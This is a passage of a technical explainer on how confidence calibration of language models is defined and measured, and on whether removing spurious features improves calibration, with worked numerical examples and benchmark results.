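# Calibration of foundation model confidence, and whether removing spurious features improves it

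## How calibration is defined and measured in language models

A machine-learning model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence are correct. Foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are often poorly calibrated. One common explanation is that they rely on cues that went with the right answer in training but do not determine it. If so, removing those cues should bring confidence closer to accuracy, and experiments can test this if they use an appropriate measure.

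Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being right. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to its answers but gets 60 per cent of them right is overconfident by 30 points. A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data without determining it. For example, if the longest option is correct in most of the multiple-choice questions a model learns from, length is a spurious feature. A model that picks the longest option has learnt a shortcut, which fails when a short option is correct. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training, the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or its outputs that aims to reduce reliance on such a feature. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) warned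 that high scores on tests of knowledge might come from superficial signals in the training data that do not carry over to new cases, and gave this as a reason to study confidence.

In symbols, with $c$ for the confidence attached to an answer, a model is calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The condition applies to groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It is called confidence calibration, and it is the weakest of three conditions that *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes. Confidence calibration concerns only the answer the model ranks highest. Classwise calibration applies the same condition to the probability of each possible answer. Distribution calibration applies it to the whole forecast. Among all questions where a model assigns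 probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to three options, those options should be right 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The measurements of language models discussed below concern confidence calibration.

### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the model's confidence from these probabilities or from the text itself.

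For a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer option. The prompt lists the options under letters, and the researcher looks up the probability of each letter at the point where the answer would begin. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, keeping only the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The method takes only one pass through the model, but it needs a fixed list of options and access to the output scores, which text-only interfaces do not provide.

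Free-form answers have no letters to look up, so the natural substitute is the probability of the whole generated sequence, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $X$ is the question and $Y$ the answer. This again needs the output scores, and it brings two complications. The product shrinks with length: ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, however sure the model is of the content. Some researchers therefore average over length. The product also splits one meaning among its wordings. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the probability of the correct description of a character rose from 0.04 to 0.94 when "dedicated" replaced "devoted". They responded by translating each candidate answer into another language and back to collect paraphrases, adding up the paraphrases' probabilities, and dividing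 by the total over all candidates.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer. This works with any model that returns text, which is why most published figures for commercial models rest on stated percentages. In longer texts, the model can instead express its confidence in a phrase such as "I am certain that", which the researcher must then convert into a number. The timing of the request affects what the estimate measures. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models working at a computer's command line, elicits a forecast of success before the model attempts the task, when it has seen only the instructions. The study averages five estimates because a model's replies vary from run to run. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, collects the number while the model writes the proof, so the estimate can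 draw on the work already done.

The remaining method measures agreement among samples. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of runs that give the same answer as the confidence in that answer. If 90 of 100 runs name the same band, the confidence is 0.9. This works without output scores, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question and requires a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. It also measures consistency, and consistent answers can be wrong. A spurious feature in the question is present in every run and can push all of them to the same wrong answer, which then gets a confidence of 1.

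The four readings can disagree because they measure different things. If a model puts probability 0.55 on option B and always outputs its most probable token, it answers B in every run, and agreement is 1.0. Asked for its confidence as a percentage, the same model may write "90%", because it generates that number as text and nothing in the procedure ties it to the 0.55. Later training can also shift the output probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the finding in OpenAI's GPT-4 report that reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened calibration relative to the base model. A result about one reading is therefore only weak evidence about another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of stated confidence, leaves the comparison with output probabilities to future work.

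### The measures, on ten answers

No finite test can check the definition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model fall below it.

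Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in total, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ for the accuracy and average confidence in that bin,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Maximum calibration error takes the worst bin instead of the average:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_b \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

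A third variant, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count more. It is never smaller than ECE on the same bins.

The Brier score uses no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

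The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score only by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with probability $q$, the expected penalty for claiming $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half:

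$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no separation at all.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Maximum calibration error is 0.3, RMS calibration error is about 0.21, and the Brier score is 0.285. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the two tie in twelve. AUROC is therefore 0.5, which means the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

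If the same model states 0.6 for all ten answers, its average confidence equals its average accuracy, so ECE drops to zero. AUROC is still 0.5, and the scores still don't show which answers to trust. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses such a constant confidence to argue that calibration cannot be the only criterion. A debiasing intervention that moves every confidence score towards the average accuracy would likewise look like a success on ECE alone.

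The Brier score catches part of this. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_b(1 - \mathrm{acc}_b).$$

The left-hand sum is the squared RMS calibration error. The right-hand sum shrinks as bins separate right answers from wrong ones, or as accuracy rises above one half. For the ten answers, the left-hand sum is 0.045 and the right-hand sum is 0.24. If the model stated a confidence of 0.6 for every answer, the left-hand sum would fall to zero and the right-hand sum would stay at 0.24. A lower Brier score after debiasing can come from better accuracy alone. For example, if a model with constant confidence is perfectly calibrated both before and after debiasing, and its accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, its score falls from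 0.24 to 0.09.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, describe a real case in which the measures diverge. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to attach a probability to each. They excluded 13, either because a solution already existed or because the question was defective as written. Of the remaining 87, the model settled nine.

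| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

ECE is 0.513, which matches, up to rounding, the difference between the average stated probability (0.617) and the share of problems solved (0.103), because the average stated probability exceeds the solved share in every bin. The Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting one half for every problem. However, the AUROC of 0.714 shows that the model ranks problems better than chance. Four of the 17 problems rated 0.75 or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to try the highest-rated problems first, even though the ratings are too high as probabilities.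 These results include only nine solved problems, and the model made no forecasts below 0.5 because it chose only problems that it rated at least that high. Maximum calibration error would be 0.9, but that value would depend on a single problem.

### What moves the numbers besides the model

Calibration measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on how researchers group answers into bins. With too few bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. For example, a model might give five answers at 0.9 confidence and get three right, then give five at 0.5 and get four right. Its confidence is 0.3 too high on the first group and 0.3 too low on the second. Putting each group in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.3, but putting all ten answers in one bin gives zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7.

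ECE is biased upward when there are too many bins or too few answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at confidence 0.7 will not always get exactly seven right, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between its confidence and its accuracy. With a thousand answers, the average gap is about 0.01. With only one answer per bin, ECE becomes the average distance between confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, which is 0.42 for this model. The bias is worst on the small subsets used to study spurious features, such as the few test questions on which a cue points to the wrong answer.

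Bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of answers. Language models' confidence tends to be close to 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave most of the others nearly empty. For that reason, Hao and colleagues use 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes 20 bins of equal width. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether models stand by their judgements, sorts answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 50, while *TCSAlgBench* sets the corresponding parameter to 40. ECE values cannot be converted from one binning method to another, so values from different papers are not directly comparable. A change in ECE is meaningful only if the bins and the number of test questions stayed the same.

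The Brier score has a similar trap in its definition. The version above scores one number per question, the confidence in the chosen answer, and runs from 0 to 1. Another version adds up the squared errors over all the options:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability on option $k$ and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A model that puts all its probability on a wrong option collects 1 for that option and 1 for the neglected correct one, so this version runs up to 2. For a uniform guess over four options the one-number version gives 0.1875 and the summed version 0.75. A reader who meets a Brier score of 0.4 has to find out which formula produced it before calling it good or bad.

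Measured calibration depends on the test questions as much as on the formula. A model that always states 0.6 is calibrated on an exam where it scores 60 per cent and overconfident by 30 points on one where it scores 30 per cent. Selecting among candidate answers can also change calibration on a single set of questions. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that when answers were taken singly, those to which its verifier model gave 80 to 90 per cent confidence were right 92 per cent of the time. When the same verifier picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, accuracy in that confidence band fell to 78 per cent. Picking the highest score favours candidates that the verifier overrates.

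Calibration error is also a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two extreme cases in which a model always states zero confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and 100 per cent if they are all correct. Evaluations of a debiased model therefore always need to report accuracy alongside calibration.

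### Temperature scaling, the cheap alternative

Overconfidence has a remedy that leaves the model's knowledge, and its shortcuts, untouched. Temperature scaling divides all the option scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_k$ is the score of option $k$. Take four options with scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ the leading option has probability 0.81, and at $T = 2$ it has 0.55. As $T$ grows the probabilities approach equality, and as it nears zero the leading option takes everything. The order of the options never changes, so the model's answer and its accuracy stay as they were. To choose $T$, a researcher takes labelled questions that the model did not train on and picks the value that makes their correct answers most probable, by minimising the average of $-\log p$ for the correct option.

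Temperature scaling comes from work on image and text classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger examined the overconfidence of neural classifiers and helped make ECE and temperature scaling standard tools. Jiang and colleagues later applied temperature scaling to three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, whose confidence scores clustered near 0 and 1, and found that it helped with all three.

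Related methods fit slightly more parameters. Platt scaling passes a score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, a slope and an offset. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the model's accuracy in that bin on held-out questions. It also works for stated percentages. If histogram binning were fitted to the ten answers above and applied to those same answers, it would assign 0.6 to the answers given at both 0.9 and 0.6, and ECE would be zero.

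These corrections can reduce ECE substantially without retraining. Hao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its ECE on held-out MMLU questions fell from 0.183 to 0.090. Temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's ECE on ImageNet from 0.262 to 0.030. If debiasing a model halves its ECE, that alone doesn't show that debiasing improves calibration more than fitting two numbers would. A fair test compares the debiased model with the recalibrated original, and preferably recalibrates the debiased model too.

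A single temperature $T$ gives the same confidence to two questions with identical option scores, even if the model has learned the answer to one and a spurious feature favors a wrong option in the other. Debiasing could in principle separate them, which would appear as higher AUROC, better accuracy, or better calibration within the groups of questions where the feature is misleading. With two options, temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it applies the same increasing function to every confidence. With more options, the order of confidence across questions can shift slightly, because the leading option's probability depends on the scores of all the other options.

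The method also has practical limits, since it needs output scores and labelled data. Hao and colleagues showed that a correction fitted on one half of a dataset held on the other half, which closely resembles it. This is weaker evidence than a successful test under distribution shift, where the questions differ from those used to fit the correction. Band and colleagues add that temperature scaling and similar methods apply to classification and short answers, whereas a long text contains many claims, each of which would need its own confidence.

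### How well calibrated current models are

The most widely quoted figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent, then computed the RMS calibration error. The eight models in the main results had accuracies of 2.7 to 13.4 per cent and calibration errors of 73 to 89 points.

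Those numbers are now out of date. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated on 17 September 2026, lists 55 models and gives a calibration error for 53 of them. The most accurate model answers 54.8 per cent of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate answers 46.5 per cent correctly and has an error of 20, the lowest on the list. Errors range from 20 to 57 among models with more than 30 per cent accuracy, and from 69 to 89 among those with less than 10 per cent.

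Rising accuracy alone could explain part of the fall in calibration error, and perhaps most of it, even if models' stated confidence had not changed. A model that stated 93 per cent confidence for every question would have a calibration error of about 90 at the 2.7 per cent accuracy of GPT-4o, the weakest model in Phan and colleagues' results, and of about 38 at the accuracy of the current leader. Both figures are within a point or so of the measured ones. RMS calibration error can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence is at most the sum of accuracy and error. For the leader that sum is 94 per cent, which rules out very little. For the model in second place it is 66.5 per cent, so that model's average confidence must be lower than 93 per cent. Among models that answer between 18 and 22 per cent of questions correctly, the error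 ranges from 34 to 72, so calibration also differs between models for reasons other than accuracy.

The exam also adds to the measured error. Its organisers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. This filter favours questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as failing. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on text-only questions from the original and revised versions.

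| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, revised (%) | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 40 | 46.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 45 | 43.3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 55 | 38.8 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 48.2 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 56 | 36.4 | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 30.0 | 66 | 38.2 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 73 | 29.0 | 63 |

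For each model, calibration error falls by about as much as accuracy rises, with falls of 7 to 10 points and rises of 8 to 11.5. We would expect this if stated confidence hardly changed and the models got credit for answers that the old key had marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' own repeated attempts, alongside human experts, to check the questions, which may have tilted some repairs towards the answers that models tend to give. Faulty questions explain some of the overconfidence, but most of it remains, since the lowest error in the table is still 32 points on the revised questions.

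*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests commercial models on tasks of varying difficulty and reports that they are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy between easy and hard questions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave more finely graded estimates. The conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted, with their 51-point gap, belong at the hard end, although the model was forecasting whether it would succeed at a research project, not rating an answer it had already given.

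Results are better on questions of more ordinary difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models scored better (lower) than the human tester, though a comparison with one tester on 200 questions is weak evidence. Several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, which must be due to its stated confidence, since the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Larger model size and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

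A year and a half earlier, *GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark that reveals clues one at a time, found that the best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models of that time. The two benchmarks differ too much in tasks and scoring to show a trend.

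## How a spurious feature can make a model confidently wrong

A model can be perfectly calibrated on its training data but badly overconfident in use when it relies on a spurious feature whose link to the right answer weakens after training. In a constructed case with only two features, we can compute every confidence exactly, with and without the spurious feature.

### Calibrated in training, overconfident in use

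Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common labels. It sees two features, each pointing to one of the labels. The core feature points to the right label 80 per cent of the time, in training and afterwards, while the spurious feature does so 95 per cent of the time in training. Given the label, the two features err independently.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyse the same set-up with different numbers. They use it as a simplified version of an image task in which a classifier sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digit's shape is the core feature, and its colour, red or green, is the spurious one.

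An ideal model reports the true probability of each label given both features. The core feature gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, for the label it points to, and the spurious feature gives odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Because the labels are equally common and the errors are independent, the odds multiply when the features agree and divide when they disagree:

$$\text{agree: } \frac{4 \times 19}{4 \times 19 + 1} = \frac{76}{77} \approx 0.987, \qquad \text{disagree: } \frac{19/4}{19/4 + 1} = \frac{19}{23} \approx 0.826.$$

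When the two features disagree, the model assigns 0.826 confidence to the label the spurious feature indicates, because 19 is greater than 4. The model therefore follows the spurious feature on every example, and the core feature changes only its confidence.

Now let the spurious feature become a coin flip in use, right 50 per cent of the time. There are four kinds of example:

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Model's answer | Confidence | Share in training | Share in use |
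|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 0.987 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.987 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| wrong | right | right | 0.826 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 0.826 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

In training, the features agree on 77 per cent of examples, and the model is right on 98.7 per cent of those (0.76/0.77). They disagree on the other 23 per cent, where the model is right 82.6 per cent of the time (0.19/0.23). Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

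In use the model still reports 0.987 and 0.826, because nothing in a single example reveals that the population has changed. When the features agree it is now right 80 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, 20 per cent. Each case makes up half of the examples, so overall accuracy is 50 per cent and

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.800 - 0.987| + 0.5 \times |0.200 - 0.826| \approx 0.41.$$

About three quarters of that error comes from the disagreements. A study that tracked only AUROC would not detect the failure. AUROC is 0.8 in both populations because the model's right answers still tend to have the higher of its two confidence levels.

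The damage is greater if the correlation reverses. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, shape indicates the right class 75 per cent of the time in both training sets, while colour does so 90 per cent of the time in one and 80 per cent in the other. A model that minimises its average error on the two sets predicts the class that colour indicates. If colour then indicates the wrong class 90 per cent of the time, the model is wrong equally often, and its squared loss is 0.985. A model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.375, and one that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.5.

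### What removing the spurious feature changes

A model trained on the core feature alone gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time. Both numbers stay the same however the spurious feature behaves. The comparison with the original model therefore depends on how reliable the spurious feature is in use:

| Spurious feature right in use | Accuracy, both features | ECE, both features | Brier score, both features | Accuracy, core only | ECE, core only | Brier score, core only |
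|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.04 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

Where the training correlation still holds, removing the spurious feature cannot improve calibration, because there is no calibration error to reduce, and it lowers accuracy by 15 points. This mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect better calibration when the test data resemble the training data. Real networks are rarely ideal, so ECE may still change in such a test, but the change would have a different cause.

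When the spurious feature is right 90 per cent of the time, removing it lowers ECE from 0.05 to zero, but accuracy falls by 10 points and the Brier score doubles. Removal improves the Brier score only when the feature is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. AUROC worsens in every row, falling from 0.8 to 0.5, because the core-only model has the same confidence in every answer and can no longer rank them.

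Discarding the feature also loses useful information if we know how it behaves in the new population. If it points to the wrong label 95 per cent of the time, a model that reverses it is right 95 per cent of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) applies this idea by using predictions from the stable features as provisional labels in the new population, then learning from them how the unstable features now relate to the label. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label, as in the worked case.

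The way the feature is removed matters too. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on models that choose which solver to run on a problem, compares a predictor $h$ with $\bar{h}$, the same predictor averaged over the values of the spurious feature. Its squared error in use splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h - y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{h} - y)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h - \bar{h})^2\bigr].$$

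The last term is the amount that relying on the spurious feature adds to the Brier score. The split is exact only if, when the model is in use, that feature carries no information about $y$ beyond what the core features provide, as with a coin flip. In the worked case, the Brier score of 0.373 splits into 0.208 and 0.165.

Averaging removes 0.165 of the error but leaves 0.208, more than the 0.16 of a model trained on the core feature alone, because the averaged model is underconfident. The original model assigns a probability of 0.987 or 0.174 to the label that the core feature indicates, depending on the spurious feature, and the average of the two is 0.58. The averaged model is right 80 per cent of the time at 58 per cent confidence, which gives an ECE of 0.22. Removing a feature from a trained model can therefore turn overconfidence into underconfidence, even if the removal is perfect.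 Recalibration would fix this, and the same correction would work in every population because the averaged model no longer depends on the spurious feature.

### Temperature scaling on the same case

Recalibrating the original model takes less work, but temperature scaling can help only if it is fitted on labelled examples from the new population. Fitting it on held-out examples from the training population changes nothing, because the model is already calibrated there and the best temperature is 1.

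Suppose those are available and the temperature rises without limit. Every confidence approaches 0.5, which matches the overall accuracy of 0.5, so ECE over the pooled examples approaches zero. But the model is still right 80 per cent of the time when the features agree and 20 per cent when they disagree, so its confidence is 0.3 too low in the first group and 0.3 too high in the second.

Whether ECE detects this depends on how the examples are binned. At a temperature of 100, the two confidence levels are 0.511 and 0.504. Ten bins of equal width put all the examples in the same bin, and ECE is 0.007. Two bins with equal numbers of examples separate the levels, and ECE is 0.30. The usual fitting rule would give a temperature of about 6, with confidences of 0.67 and 0.56 and an ECE of 0.25. With the two groups in separate bins, no temperature brings ECE below 0.21, because temperature scaling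 cannot lower confidence in the chosen label below one half, and the model is right only 20 per cent of the time when the features disagree.

Histogram binning does better here. When fitted on labels from the new population, it replaces a confidence of 0.987 with 0.8 and 0.826 with 0.2. With only two possible labels, 20 per cent confidence in one means 80 per cent confidence in the other, so switching the answer wherever the original confidence was 0.826 performs as well as the core-only model. This works because the model's confidence happens to show whether the features agree, which may not be true of a real model.

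### Features that a model has to use

The worked case assumes that a developer can remove the spurious feature without affecting what the core feature means, which is often false in language. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of spurious feature. Some are irrelevant to the label. A film director's name may correlate with positive reviews, but replacing the name does not change whether a review is positive. Others are necessary but not sufficient for the label. The word "not" often signals that one sentence contradicts another, and a model that predicts a contradiction whenever it sees "not" has learnt a shortcut. But without the word, nobody can tell whether the sentences contradict each other.

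They define the difference with two counterfactual probabilities. For a feature $x$ and a label $y$, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if $x$ were replaced, among examples that have both $x$ and $y$. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting $x$ in would produce $y$, among examples that have neither:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\bigl(Y_{\text{without } x} \neq y \mid x,\, y\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\bigl(Y_{\text{with } x} = y \mid \text{not } x,\, \text{not } y\bigr).$$

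Both kinds of spurious feature have low sufficiency. Irrelevant features also have low necessity, while words such as "not" have high necessity. These probabilities depend on whether the label would have changed if the feature had been different, so estimating them requires either a judgement about the task or new labels for edited examples.

One of their synthetic tasks shows how removing a necessary feature affects a model. The label is 1 if either the first two characters of a sequence match or the symbol 2 appears in it, but not both. If the symbol appears in half of the sequences, regardless of whether the characters match, an ideal model that cannot detect the symbol would assign each label a probability of 0.5 and be right half the time. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, even though a model that detects the symbol could be right every time.

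Experiments on a real task gave a similar contrast. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a text model from 2019, on this task and then repeatedly projected out the directions in its internal representation that encoded a given feature. They did this for an irrelevant feature, a double exclamation mark they had planted in the data, and for a necessary one, the word overlap between the two sentences. Removing the exclamation-mark feature barely affected task accuracy. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was largely gone and accuracy on the hardest examples had dropped sharply.

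Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label avoids this damage but does not produce the invariance of the core-only model. A model trained on balanced examples with high word overlap still did poorly on examples with low overlap, although one trained on balanced examples with exclamation marks did about equally well with and without them. The experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, but they imply that a calibration result for an irrelevant cue such as punctuation may not hold for negation or word overlap.

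### Too little data to tell the features apart

The ideal model also knows the training distribution exactly. A real model learns from a limited sample, so it can rely on a spurious feature even if the core feature is perfectly reliable. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that separates points on a plane with a straight line. One coordinate alone determines the label, but in the training data the other rises along with it, so most of the points lie near a diagonal. The classifier draws a tilted boundary and misclassifies a large region where it has seen few examples. Much of that region is far from the boundary, where the classifier's uncertainty score is low, so many of its mistakes are confident. Collecting more labels where the classifier is uncertain would not correct the error quickly, because the confident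 mistakes lie elsewhere. The illustration uses distances and reports no calibration error, so it gives little indication of how large the problem is.

Removing a spurious feature can also raise the error when there are fewer training examples than features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression, even when the core features determine the target exactly and the spurious feature adds no information. With so few examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the learning method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

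In one of their examples, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights puts weight 2 on $z_1$ and zero on the rest. With $s$, it puts weight 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, which reduces the sum from 4 to 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ gives this second model effective weights of 2, 2 and −2 on $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Its weight on $z_2$ is exactly right, even though $z_2$ never varied in training, but its weight on $z_3$ is further off than that of the model without $s$. Removing the spurious feature therefore hurts on test examples where $z_2$ varies and helps where $z_3$ does.

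Removing a spurious feature can increase error even when the dataset is balanced. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of spurious values and targets, including lists in which the two are independent, there are training inputs and two sets of test inputs such that removal raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. Both test sets have the same spurious values and targets as the training set. The proof uses constructed inputs, so it doesn't show how often this happens with balanced data in practice, but it does rule out any guarantee based only on how the spurious feature relates to the target.

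Their experiments with neural networks used small training samples and unbalanced data. In photographs of celebrities the task was to predict lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings variable changed accuracy as follows:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings variable | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
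| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

The pattern resembles the worked case at its training correlation, with a small loss overall and a large gain where the cue misleads, but the causes may differ. According to a Stanford AI Lab article on this research, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy because the core features are noisy (as in the worked case), because the removal damages them, or because there is too little training data. More data helps only with the last. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

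Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. When they removed hair colour from a model that also had the earrings variable, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent. They didn't measure confidence, but removing a feature could similarly shift overconfidence from examples where that feature misleads to examples where another does.

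### Calibration across several domains

The worked case suggests a test for reliance on a spurious feature. A model that uses one may be calibrated in one population, but it should fail in another where the feature behaves differently. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this into a theorem. They call a classifier $f$ calibrated on several domains, such as several hospitals, if in each domain $e$

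$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\ \text{domain} = e\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that } f \text{ reports there.}$$

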